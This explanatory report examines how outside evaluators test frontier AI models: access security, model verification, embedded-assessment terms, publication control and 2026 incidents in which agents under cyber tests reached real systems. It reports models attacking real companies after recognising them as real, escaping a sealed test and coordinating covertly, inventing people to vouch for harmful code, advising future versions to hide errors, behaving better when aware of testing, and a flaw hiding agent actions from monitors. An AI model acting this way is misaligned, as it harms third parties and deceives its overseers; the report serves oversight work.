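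Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, mapped these risks for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They rated changing a model's internals as the most dangerous form of access and asking it questions as one of the least. But even questions carry a medium risk of theft, because a competitor can train a copy on the answers, as OpenAI suspected the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing. Stolen credentials make every kind of access more dangerous. In 2025, attackers used access tokens stolen from a chatbot supplier, Salesloft, to take large volumes of its customers' data.

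Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers and evaluators share responsibility for logging and reviewing test sessions. Evaluators would store transcripts securely, use accounts that expire automatically and tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within an agreed number of hours. Developers would limit access to what the task requires and keep weights in sealed environments that allow no export. These controls include no guarantee against logging or other limit on what the developer may read, so they address the developer's fear of leaks better than the evaluator's fear of exposing its questions.

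These recommendations rest mostly on expert judgement. The study drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including people from AI companies, and had support from Google. It describes its ratings as indicative and acknowledges that its examples don't necessarily involve evaluators. The LLaMA leak did involve outside researchers, but prompt logs would not have prevented it because the researchers held the weights themselves. Logging is more useful against a stolen account on a hosted model, because the developer can still cut off access.

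Tlaie and Farrell come closer to protecting both sides. They treat an evaluation as a flow of information in which each party should receive only what it needs. They rank threats by the attacker's resources and by how much deliberate intent each threat requires. An access key posted online by accident ranks lowest on both scales, and espionage by a state ranks highest. An expiry date on the key helps a lot against the accidental leak but very little against espionage, so they want several layers of protection, including sealed hardware, narrow permissions, and confidentiality agreements that carry penalties but don't weaken protection for whistleblowers.

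They also recommend logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, showing who had access to what, which computations ran and when. Such a log doesn't have to contain the questions. It could show that someone used an evaluator's key at an odd hour from an unfamiliar place, which may be enough to suspend the account. But detecting that a legitimate user had obtained instructions for a weapon would require a person or program to examine the text, though the developer need not be the one to do it.

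### Checking that the tested model is the one on sale

Testing in private is of little use if the developer supplies a different model from the one it releases. This can happen without intent to deceive, because companies often give evaluators an early version and keep training it. The UK institute has considered doing most of its testing on such substitutes, but considers it unsettled how similar they must be to the final model. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick in LMArena, a public ranking of chatbots. Meta had tuned this version for conversation, and it differed from the one people could download. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer.

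The evaluator can begin by recording the exact model version. OpenAI offers some models under dated names, such as "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23", which are more precise than a product name, but the evaluator still relies on the developer to label the model correctly.

Cryptography offers stronger evidence. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single number in the model's weights would change it. The developer could publish and digitally sign the hash of the model it sells. The evaluator would then compare it with the hash of the model under test. Tlaie and Farrell recommend such checks before an evaluation starts, so that nobody can substitute a simpler or cleaned-up model. They also recommend keeping a record of each submission that nobody can alter undetected.

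Checking a hash works well when the evaluator has the model file. With a hosted model, somebody else has to compute the hash. A sealed environment can do so and sign a statement of what it has loaded, but that proves only what the evaluator received. To show that customers get the same system, their requests would have to run in environments that report the same hash, and the hash would have to cover the product's filters, standing instructions and settings.

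Without such a system, the evaluator can compare the responses its own account gets with those ordinary accounts get, much as the West Virginia researchers did. Suppose the evaluator's account asks for the fake bank message 100 times and gets it 30 times, while ordinary accounts get it 55 times out of 100. If the model were the same, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand comparisons. If the ordinary accounts got it only 36 times, the difference could easily be chance. A large gap still doesn't prove cheating, because the developer may be trying out an update on some customers or applying different filters to business accounts, but the evaluator can ask the developer to explain that specific difference.

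Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep access to the same model after the developer has replaced it, so that others can repeat the test later. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. They set out four levels of assurance, and only at the highest could auditors rule out significant deception by the company. They consider the top two levels technically and organizationally infeasible for now.

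## Terms agreed between developers and outside evaluators

Outside evaluators must reach an agreement with a company before they can see how it trains and monitors its models. For years, most agreements with evaluators covered testing a model through an API, often shortly before release. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also began letting small teams into their offices. This made terms harder to agree on, because people working inside a company can learn far more than how its models answer questions.

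### What an agreement settles

The developer and evaluator first have to agree on the scope, which is the question the evaluator is there to answer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes evaluators who check the developer's own tests, attack the model with different methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. The scope affects what an evaluator can find. Someone who reviews only the design of a biology test may notice that it measures textbook knowledge instead of the ability to make a weapon, but will miss a programming error that shows up only when the test runs.

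Charnock and colleagues' paper on embedded assessments divides evaluators' access into infrastructure, staff and documents. An evaluator with only the documents learns how a monitoring system is supposed to work. One who can also talk to staff might hear from an engineer that her team switched part of it off last month, and one with access to the system itself can check whether she is right.

The two sides must also decide where the evaluators work, on whose machines, and whether an employee accompanies them. These choices largely determine who holds the notes. In the summer 2026 pilot at OpenAI, the researchers used the company's devices on its premises, so anything they saved on those devices stayed there. Evaluators who take notes away have to protect them. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes advice from outside security experts, audits at least once a year,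 and automated alerts that escalate if nobody resolves them within 12 hours. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys and later probed its public systems. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. A developer could still reasonably worry about the theft of a key to an unreleased model.

METR takes no payment from developers for its evaluations and relies on other funding. Its *Updates* records commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Other evaluators have closer commercial ties to developers. Faculty, one of Anthropic's evaluators, belongs to Accenture, which sells services built on Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI's evaluators include Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report by The Information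 that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. These ties don't prove bias, but readers of either firm's findings should know about them.

The terms on publication matter most to people outside the agreement. A developer may have a right to comment on a draft, redact it or approve it. Evaluators can ignore comments, and they still control any text that isn't redacted. A developer with a right of approval can block the report altogether. It may never need to, because evaluators who need approval have a reason to write a report the developer will accept.

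The two sides should also decide in advance what happens if the evaluator finds something serious. Charnock and colleagues want developers to make a senior employee formally accountable for responding. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The most serious would eventually go to a government body if nobody else had dealt with them.

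### What developers and evaluators ask for

Developers want to decide when outsiders test their models and how deeply. The Frontier Model Forum reports that its members bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", depending on the model, the risk and the assessor's qualifications. It suggests that a targeted check of the developer's own results may be enough for a model far from any dangerous capability. It also warns that outsiders may be unable to repeat a test fully without learning company secrets. It adds that few organizations can do this work well, and that they design their studies so differently that their results are hard to compare. The Forum says it is describing current practice, since no agreed standards existed.

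This approach avoids wasting scarce evaluators on weak models. But the judgement that a model is weak is usually based on the developer's own tests, which an outsider might want to question.

Evaluators want minimum terms that do not depend on the developer's judgement. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organizations, has endorsed embedded assessments and outlined minimum conditions for making them credible. In September 2026 evaluators published a letter of minimum conditions, signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The letter calls for independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation in The Indian Express. On 14 October METR proposed more specific terms, asking developers to let evaluators interview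 staff privately, publish in a timely way, and disclose redactions and limits on access, NDTV reported.

Charnock and colleagues also propose that evaluators start with the same access as a company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. The developer would have to grant any further request unless it had a specific reason to refuse and shared that reason with the evaluators. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months, and the developer would then have to say which recommendations it meant to adopt.

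Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing group AVERI, makes a technical case for the same parity. Models increasingly recognize tests, so an evaluator who sees only their answers may see unusually good behaviour. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing passages about whether the situation was a test raised the rate of covert rule-breaking from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary customer can't edit a hosted model's reasoning this way.

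Some of the evidence never appears in a model's reasoning. In the internal workings of its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic found signs that the model had recognized a test at a rate of 6.5%, but the model wrote this down at a rate of only 0.8%. Apollo has an interest in deeper access, and the o3 experiment concerns a single model. But Anthropic had no such interest, and its result suggests that reading a model's reasoning misses most cases of test recognition. Developers can grant more access than they usually do. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its exercise, including the models' unedited reasoning.

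### How the actual arrangements compare

In March 2026, METR carried out the first embedded assessment, testing Anthropic's monitoring by attacking it. That summer, METR and Redwood Research did two separate jobs at OpenAI, the monitoring review and an investigation of how its agents behaved when they broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced longer arrangements in the autumn.

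| Arrangement | What the evaluators examine | Main limits | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | Internal monitoring, by one person for three weeks | Only part of the monitoring systems | METR published an account |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, Hugging Face investigation, summer 2026 | Agents' behaviour, over six days | No queries to the model and no direct access to infrastructure data | Public report with OpenAI's redactions |
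| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, monitoring pilot, 21 July to 11 August 2026 | Code, documents and some staff, by one researcher from each | Escorts, and OpenAI devices that stayed on site | Broad summary; evaluators could not disclose redactions independently |
| Anthropic's first tier, October 2026 (SecureBio) | One chapter of a risk report | Narrow questions and limited information | Needs Anthropic's approval |
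| Anthropic's second tier | More information than the first tier | No employee-like access | No approval; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions |
| Anthropic's third tier (METR) | Internal systems, by six people with offices and company hardware | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Similar to the second tier |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research, November 2026 | Whether models covertly work against their developers, by six people for four months | Agreed claims, models and periods; approved staff only | Two reports, with redaction and attestation rules |
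| OpenAI and METR, November 2026 | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | First phase covers only that run | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| OpenAI and Goodfire, November 2026 | Models' internal workings during training | Work mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers | Findings as the work progresses |
| OpenAI and Transluce, November 2026 | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Tests that follow the main training | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
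| US and UK government institutes | Models and products, in some cases before release | Voluntary for the company | Some results public |

METR's work at OpenAI covers reinforcement learning, a type of training in which a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks. METR sets its own priorities within the chosen training run and can question saved versions of the model. At the time of OpenAI's announcement, the two organizations had only a preliminary agreement for a second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.

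The Hugging Face investigation had the weakest access of the embedded projects. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Charnock and colleagues add that the investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The investigators still praised the access they eventually got.

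Anthropic and OpenAI drew up their autumn terms differently. Anthropic started from the access its own risk assessors have and excluded a few categories. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. OpenAI instead started with a question for each evaluator and chose the access needed to answer it. In its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI offers "some of the same internal resources our researchers use".

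OpenAI's method works well when both sides know where the danger is. Anthropic's gives evaluators a better chance of finding a fault that nobody anticipated, such as the mislabelled traffic that METR found in March. But even METR may lack information it needs about a model's architecture. Some designs let a model do more of its reasoning in a form people can't read, and an evaluator who can't see the architecture may find it harder to tell whether this is happening.

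Six people also can't cover a whole company. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objected that those examiners work in teams and have decades of practice, while METR's six will struggle just to read what the company produces. A small team can still find real faults, though it can't establish that no others exist. One person found several previously unknown weaknesses at Anthropic in three weeks.

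### What the government institutes agreed

The institutes' agreements are older and voluntary. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which the government later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before and after release. It conducted its first evaluation, of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, jointly with its British counterpart. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the model completed 90% of the non-expert cyber tasks and 36% of those at apprentice level, and that jailbreaks got it to answer requests it should have refused. The institutes published these results even though some were unflattering.

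OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives an example of what continued access can achieve. CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, to learn how the system was built. It then attacked the released version and found two security weaknesses. The team first thought OpenAI's other defenses made the weaknesses useless to an attacker, but later got past those defenses by combining the weaknesses with a technique for hijacking the agent. The full attack worked about half the time. A tester with only a few days and no knowledge of the design might well have concluded that the weaknesses were useless and stopped there.

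This is OpenAI's own account of a success, so it contains little about how the two sides handle disagreements. Government teams have some advantages over private ones. They may know classified details about weapons that companies don't know, and they don't move on to a competing AI company as easily as a consultant does. But a company that voluntarily agreed to one test can decline the next.

### How Apollo's terms work in practice

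OpenAI's most detailed published terms are with Apollo, which will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to work against their developers, that strong testing does not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. The first report will cover the claim about training, and the second will cover the other three. Both will include the questions Apollo could not assess.

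Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo researcher that a training task rewarded the model for hiding a mistake. This is a realistic concern, because OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol left notes during training advising its future versions to hide errors from users. Apollo's options depend first on whether OpenAI has approved the engineer to talk with the team. If it hasn't and the engineer approaches Apollo, the researcher has to involve OpenAI before they can discuss the matter in substance. Apollo can suggest people for approval, but OpenAI decides.

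Apollo can talk to the engineer if she is on the approved list, but it cannot publish what she says on her word alone. It may look for independent proof. OpenAI has agreed to supply relevant code and data, including training results with the rewards and the model's available reasoning, so Apollo might find the task there and could then publish the finding. If OpenAI asked it to remove the wording of the task as confidential, Apollo could explain how the removal affects its conclusions.

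The task might instead belong to a model or period outside the agreement. Apollo would then need an attestation, a formal confirmation from OpenAI that the statement is true. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but could not publish what the engineer said. Readers would know that something was missing, but not whether it was a trivial detail or a serious fault.

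There is a sensible reason for attestation. An engineer may misremember or know only part of the story, and a false accusation in a public report is hard to undo. Financial auditors also ask managers to confirm important statements in writing. But if managers refuse, the company usually doesn't get a clean audit opinion, and auditors can take account of what employees tell them. A refusal would hurt OpenAI only if readers treated it as a bad sign.

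OpenAI may withhold material for security reasons, to protect intellectual property or because sharing it is technically impractical, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It agreed not to withhold or redact data merely because they are unfavourable, but the same information can be both unfavourable and confidential. For example, the rewards used to train a model are a trade secret and also the best evidence of whether training encouraged deception. In such a case, Apollo can keep its conclusion but may lose the evidence that would let readers check it.

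### Who decides what the public reads

A Reuters investigation, carried by The Indian Express, found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication. Two people familiar with the talks said both companies wanted strict editorial control as late as 5 October. This conflicted with their public promises. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

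Anthropic and OpenAI both disputed the description. Anthropic said it did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew had control over their own methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models work and built a relationship with the company. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

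One of the anonymous sources said the talks with Anthropic had progressed by 8 October. The terms Anthropic announced a week later support parts of both accounts. METR can publish without approval, and Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the information. But SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after its current review, so a new evaluator depends on the company it is assessing for better terms.

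OpenAI's description of its standard practice didn't match every arrangement. Reuters reported that on 22 October METR and Redwood said they could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions to their summary of the summer monitoring pilot, though they expected more openness in future.

A contract that Reuters saw suggests how a company can control what evaluators publish without asking for a veto. Some evaluators need the company's consent to publish confidential information. If nearly everything they learn inside the company counts as confidential, they need consent for nearly everything worth reporting. Agreeing in advance on narrow categories of confidential information therefore matters more than a general promise of independence.

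Evaluators may also hold back when no clause requires it. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report after hearing from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they said their decisions about what to write and redact were shaped by the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. Few evaluators are so candid about this pressure. Better contract terms would only partly relieve it, because the developer would still decide whom to invite next time.

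The companies' concern for their secrets is at least partly genuine, since both may soon sell shares to the public at enormous valuations. Evaluators' files also now pose a more concrete legal risk to OpenAI. California sued the company in the month OpenAI announced its evaluators, and the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control.

### The gap between OpenAI's pledge and its terms

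On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Critics compared the November terms with that promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She objected that evaluators discover their blind spots by talking to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

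OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and have a way to obtain statements about things they learn informally. Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

The critics are right that the terms don't match the pledge. An employee who could speak only to approved colleagues, about agreed models, would not have an ordinary employee's access. OpenAI's reply explains only why it might start small. The work could still be valuable. Mowshowitz thinks the terms fall short, but praises the choice of evaluators and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. OpenAI says the assessments support its commitments under the voluntary White House Accord.

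### The dismissed researchers

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI's public statement did not name the organization. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's Hugging Face investigation. In a post that appears in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said the company told him he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details. He also said that talking to METR was his job.

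Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations, which he took to imply a leak. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property and called the dismissals pretextual, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust beyond what the three had described. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces the statement, in which OpenAI also promised to go ahead with outside assessors.

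OpenAI has published no evidence that would let outsiders judge which of these accounts is right, and it says it generally keeps employment matters private. Either way, other employees may now hesitate to answer evaluators' questions. An agreement can reduce that fear by stating beforehand what staff may share. Anthropic's short list of forbidden subjects does this fairly well, since an employee can check a question against it. Protection from retaliation would also have to cover employees who talk to evaluators, because an evaluator who keeps her access still learns little if employees are afraid to talk to her.

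### Why companies watch embedded evaluators more closely

A remote tester sees mostly what the company chooses to send through an API. An evaluator working on site may overhear plans for the next model or come across code unrelated to the assessment. Companies therefore want more control over evaluators who get more access. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, supervising them, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they take off site, and making them wait before they join a rival. According to Reuters, the companies also discussed having employees observe embedded teams and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

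Physical control also makes some access possible. A company that would not send its monitoring code to an outsider's laptop may show it to someone on a locked-down machine in its own office. In the summer pilot, the researchers were escorted and used company devices, and they had access to OpenAI's internal code. They found a weakness that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes.

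The evaluator gives up privacy in return. A non-logging guarantee can protect test questions sent to a hosted model, but an escort can see which files a researcher opens and whom she visits, and can often guess what she suspects. This does limited harm when she is looking for software flaws, which will usually still be there an hour later. It does much more harm during an interview, because an employee who thinks the company ignored a warning is unlikely to say so in front of an escort. METR has requested private interviews, which would avoid this problem and still let the company control the machines and documents.

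### What unannounced assessments would change

An evaluator who is allowed to arrive without warning can see how a company behaves on an ordinary day. Charnock and colleagues list unannounced assessments, held at the evaluator's discretion, as one option for timing, but they recommend continuous assessment. A permanent team gets some of the same benefit without surprise visits, because it can pick alerts from a recent day and ask how the company handled them before anyone has prepared an answer.

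Surprise would add little to some of the work already done. The Hugging Face investigators, for example, needed complete transcripts and a model they could question, and arriving unannounced would not have provided either. Surprise matters more in a test of how people respond, such as one in which an evaluator makes an internal agent behave suspiciously to see whether the monitoring system raises an alarm and whether somebody acts on it. Staff who know the date will be watching their screens, so the evaluator needs to withhold it to learn whether an alarm at three in the morning reaches anyone.

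For outsiders to test without the developer present, the company would have to give up the power to approve each interview or piece of software as the need arose. Both sides would instead have to agree on access, devices and security checks in advance. Someone at the company would also have to know about the test, or staff might mistake it for a real incident and shut down systems or call the police. European financial authorities address this problem in TIBER-EU, their programme for simulated cyberattacks on banks. A small control team at the bank knows about the attack and can stop it, but the staff who defend the bank's systems do not know it is coming.

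## Outside tests that reached real systems

Somebody needs the power to stop a test, especially if the system being tested can act by itself. An AI agent can run programs and use the internet for hours without further instructions, so a test of its hacking skills can become a real attack. This happened in 2026 with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Many of the published cases come from tests that outsiders ran or hosted, and these cases are the best evidence that outside testing needs some supervision. But OpenAI itself ran the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

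### The tests in Irregular's environment

Several developers use Irregular, a security firm based in Tel Aviv, to test their models before release. In a typical exercise, called "capture the flag", the model has to break into a made-up company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Developers switch off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, which is safe only if the model can't reach a real computer.

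Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the company's models had broken into the systems of three organizations. The models were told that they had no internet access, but Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and the machines were online.

In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, obtained login details and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. It continued even after identifying the systems as real in its written reasoning. In another exercise, Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public library. Fifteen real computers ran the package before the library's security systems removed it about an hour later. One of the computers belonged to a security company,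 and Mythos used that company's login details to get further into the company's systems. In the third exercise, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Other developers had similar cases. According to OpenAI (2026), one of its models broke into a real website whose name matched that of a fictional target. Meta blamed Irregular's misconfiguration for an incident in which its model exploited a flaw in another company's service, as The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May, by guessing a password or using login details that someone had left in public. Google says the model stopped each time it recognized a real company, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up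 hacking three real companies?*

Irregular's account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, traces the disclosures to one underlying issue in "a single evaluation scenario". This seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. An open internet connection may explain all three, but fixing one exercise would not have prevented the other two. Irregular also did not give the total number of incidents or any dates. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," the computer scientist Alan Woodward said in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

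### The British institute's test

The UK's AI Security Institute gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. It ran 122 tests of seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of the tests, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that the institute had not approved, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 tests, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single test.

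In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer spotted the code and rejected it. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

The instructions were part of the problem. They listed the networks the agents could attack, but didn't specify what the agents could do on the internet. In some runs, an error in the instructions also made the task look impossible by legitimate means. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so better instructions would probably reduce the problem without removing it.

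### The breach in OpenAI's own testing

According to SecurityBrief, OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards for the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and had meant to isolate the test except for a channel for installing software. The models got out through previously unknown flaws and took the test answers from a Hugging Face database. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers later said the models had used an internal message board to help one another without the company's knowledge.

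The intrusion lasted until 13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI did not say until 21 July that its models were responsible.

The programmer Simon Willison records another such failure in his log of accidental AI attacks (Willison, 2026). The Wikimedia Foundation found that OpenAI's agents had edited its sites without authorization and tried to misuse a note-taking tool. The edits apparently began on 12 May, and Wikimedia reported them in October after looking for such activity. Willison thinks the agents were probably in training at the time.

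These cases show that tests need containment even when the developer is in charge. They don't show that developers are more careless than outsiders, since developers probably run many more tests and nobody has published the totals needed to compare the rates.

### Who noticed and who was told

| Models and targets | Who ran the test | When | Who found the problem | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models; three organizations | Anthropic, in Irregular's environment | From April | Anthropic, on 23–24 July | Irregular and the organizations on 27 July, though one had not responded by 30 July |
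| OpenAI model; one website | Irregular | Date not public | Irregular | OpenAI on 29 July |
| Gemini; three companies | Irregular | May | Irregular told Google in late July | Google says the companies know; public on 18 September |
| Meta's Muse Spark; one company | Irregular | Date not public | Irregular told the developers in late July | Public on 5 August |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol; a software project and others | UK AI Security Institute | 25–28 July | The institute, on 28 July | OpenAI on 3 August; GitHub, the platform that hosts the project, before publication |
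| OpenAI models; Hugging Face | OpenAI | July | Hugging Face announced it first | OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July |

Anthropic had the records of its April runs for about three months before anyone checked them for internet access. Representative Casar's office wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic had already conceded that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

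Spot checks would probably have missed the breaches, which occurred in six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed. A person who read 1,000 transcripts chosen at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of them.

The two victim organizations that Anthropic had been in touch with by 30 July had not known about the break-ins either. They learned of them largely because OpenAI had published an account of its own failure, which prompted Anthropic to search its files. Anthropic then alerted Irregular, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later.

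This is a strong argument for publishing such incidents even when they do little damage. Google told the three companies and the authorities, but did not think a public announcement was necessary because Gemini had stopped and caused no harm. It confirmed the breaches about seven weeks after hearing from Irregular, when The Wall Street Journal reported them. By then the other developers knew about the fault, so the delay may not have exposed anyone to further attacks. But it left the public with incomplete information about how often tests go wrong.

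### What developers and evaluators changed

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began. The company also paused some higher-risk training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). On 31 August it announced that external tests had resumed. Reuters reported that external tests had stopped for "several weeks" and internal tests only briefly. A longer pause for outsiders is understandable after a fault in an outsider's environment, but it meant that for a while Anthropic was checking its unreleased models with less outside scrutiny.

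The new measures include a program that looks for dangerous behaviour while a model is running, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic also planned new rules for outside testers and moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (a fault in the model's own aims or conduct). By the end of August it also blamed two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task. A properly sealed network would be enough if poor configuration were the only cause, but if the models' conduct also contributed, someone has to watch what they do. Anthropic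 later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment this severe. It added a test that recreates a misconfigured exercise with no legitimate solution.

The British institute will now require a specific justification for internet access. It is building controls that limit where agents can go and introducing monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Irregular promised more human review of transcripts, a team to challenge its assumptions about containment, and an open paper on good practice. OpenAI began a review of how it agrees on scope, isolation, monitoring and stop conditions with outside testers, and later said it would give them recommended security controls for higher-risk work.

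These are mostly promises by the organizations involved, and outsiders have few ways to enforce them. A letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called instead for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties.

### What a safe test requires

Before a run, the evaluator should check that the test environment is sealed. Reading the configuration isn't enough, so someone should try to reach an outside address from every machine the model will use. Irregular points out that a fictional company's name can become a real web address after the exercise is written, so someone also has to recheck the names before each run. The instructions should describe the network accurately and state which systems the model may touch.

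Developers often leave little time for this. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. A developer that sets such a deadline shares responsibility for the checks its evaluator skips.

Checks beforehand can't catch everything. OpenAI's models escaped through a flaw that nobody knew about, so somebody also has to monitor the run. Irregular argues that monitoring is hard because the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity by design. It says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Justin Elze of the consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that Irregular should have solved this before it offered its services.

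In a sealed test, any connection to an outside address is a reason to stop, however harmless it looks, and it is easier to spot than hostile behaviour. The British institute's general security monitoring caught its problem in roughly this way, by flagging unusual data leaving a test system. If the test allows internet access, the address alone is a weaker signal, because GitHub is a normal place for an agent to find tools. The monitor then also has to look for conduct such as opening accounts or writing to strangers.

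Whoever receives the alarm must be able to end the test without asking for permission. The institute ended all its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. But ending a run doesn't remove what an agent has left behind. Agents in the institute's test found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online, and the institute had to work with GitHub to clean them up.

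Notice should go first to those whose systems the model entered, because they may need to change passwords or warn their own customers. Anthropic notified the organizations three days after identifying its incidents, a period that included a weekend. The developer also needs prompt notice, since the same model may be running in other tests. The institute told OpenAI six days after the alarm.

These duties are justified when a tester gives a model tools and a network connection, especially if its safeguards are off. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents. The duties would be excessive for most outside testing, such as when a professor asks a chatbot to write a fake bank message but gives it no way to send one.

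### Safety monitoring without watching the evaluator's methods

Much of what a safety monitor needs is different from what an evaluator wants to hide. To detect and stop a model leaving a sealed network, the monitor needs the list of permitted addresses, a live record of connections and a way to cut them off, but not the questions, the scoring rules or the evaluator's notes. A developer could cite these incidents as grounds for watching every outside test, but the evaluator's own security staff can do this job, as the British institute's did, or the two sides can appoint a third party.

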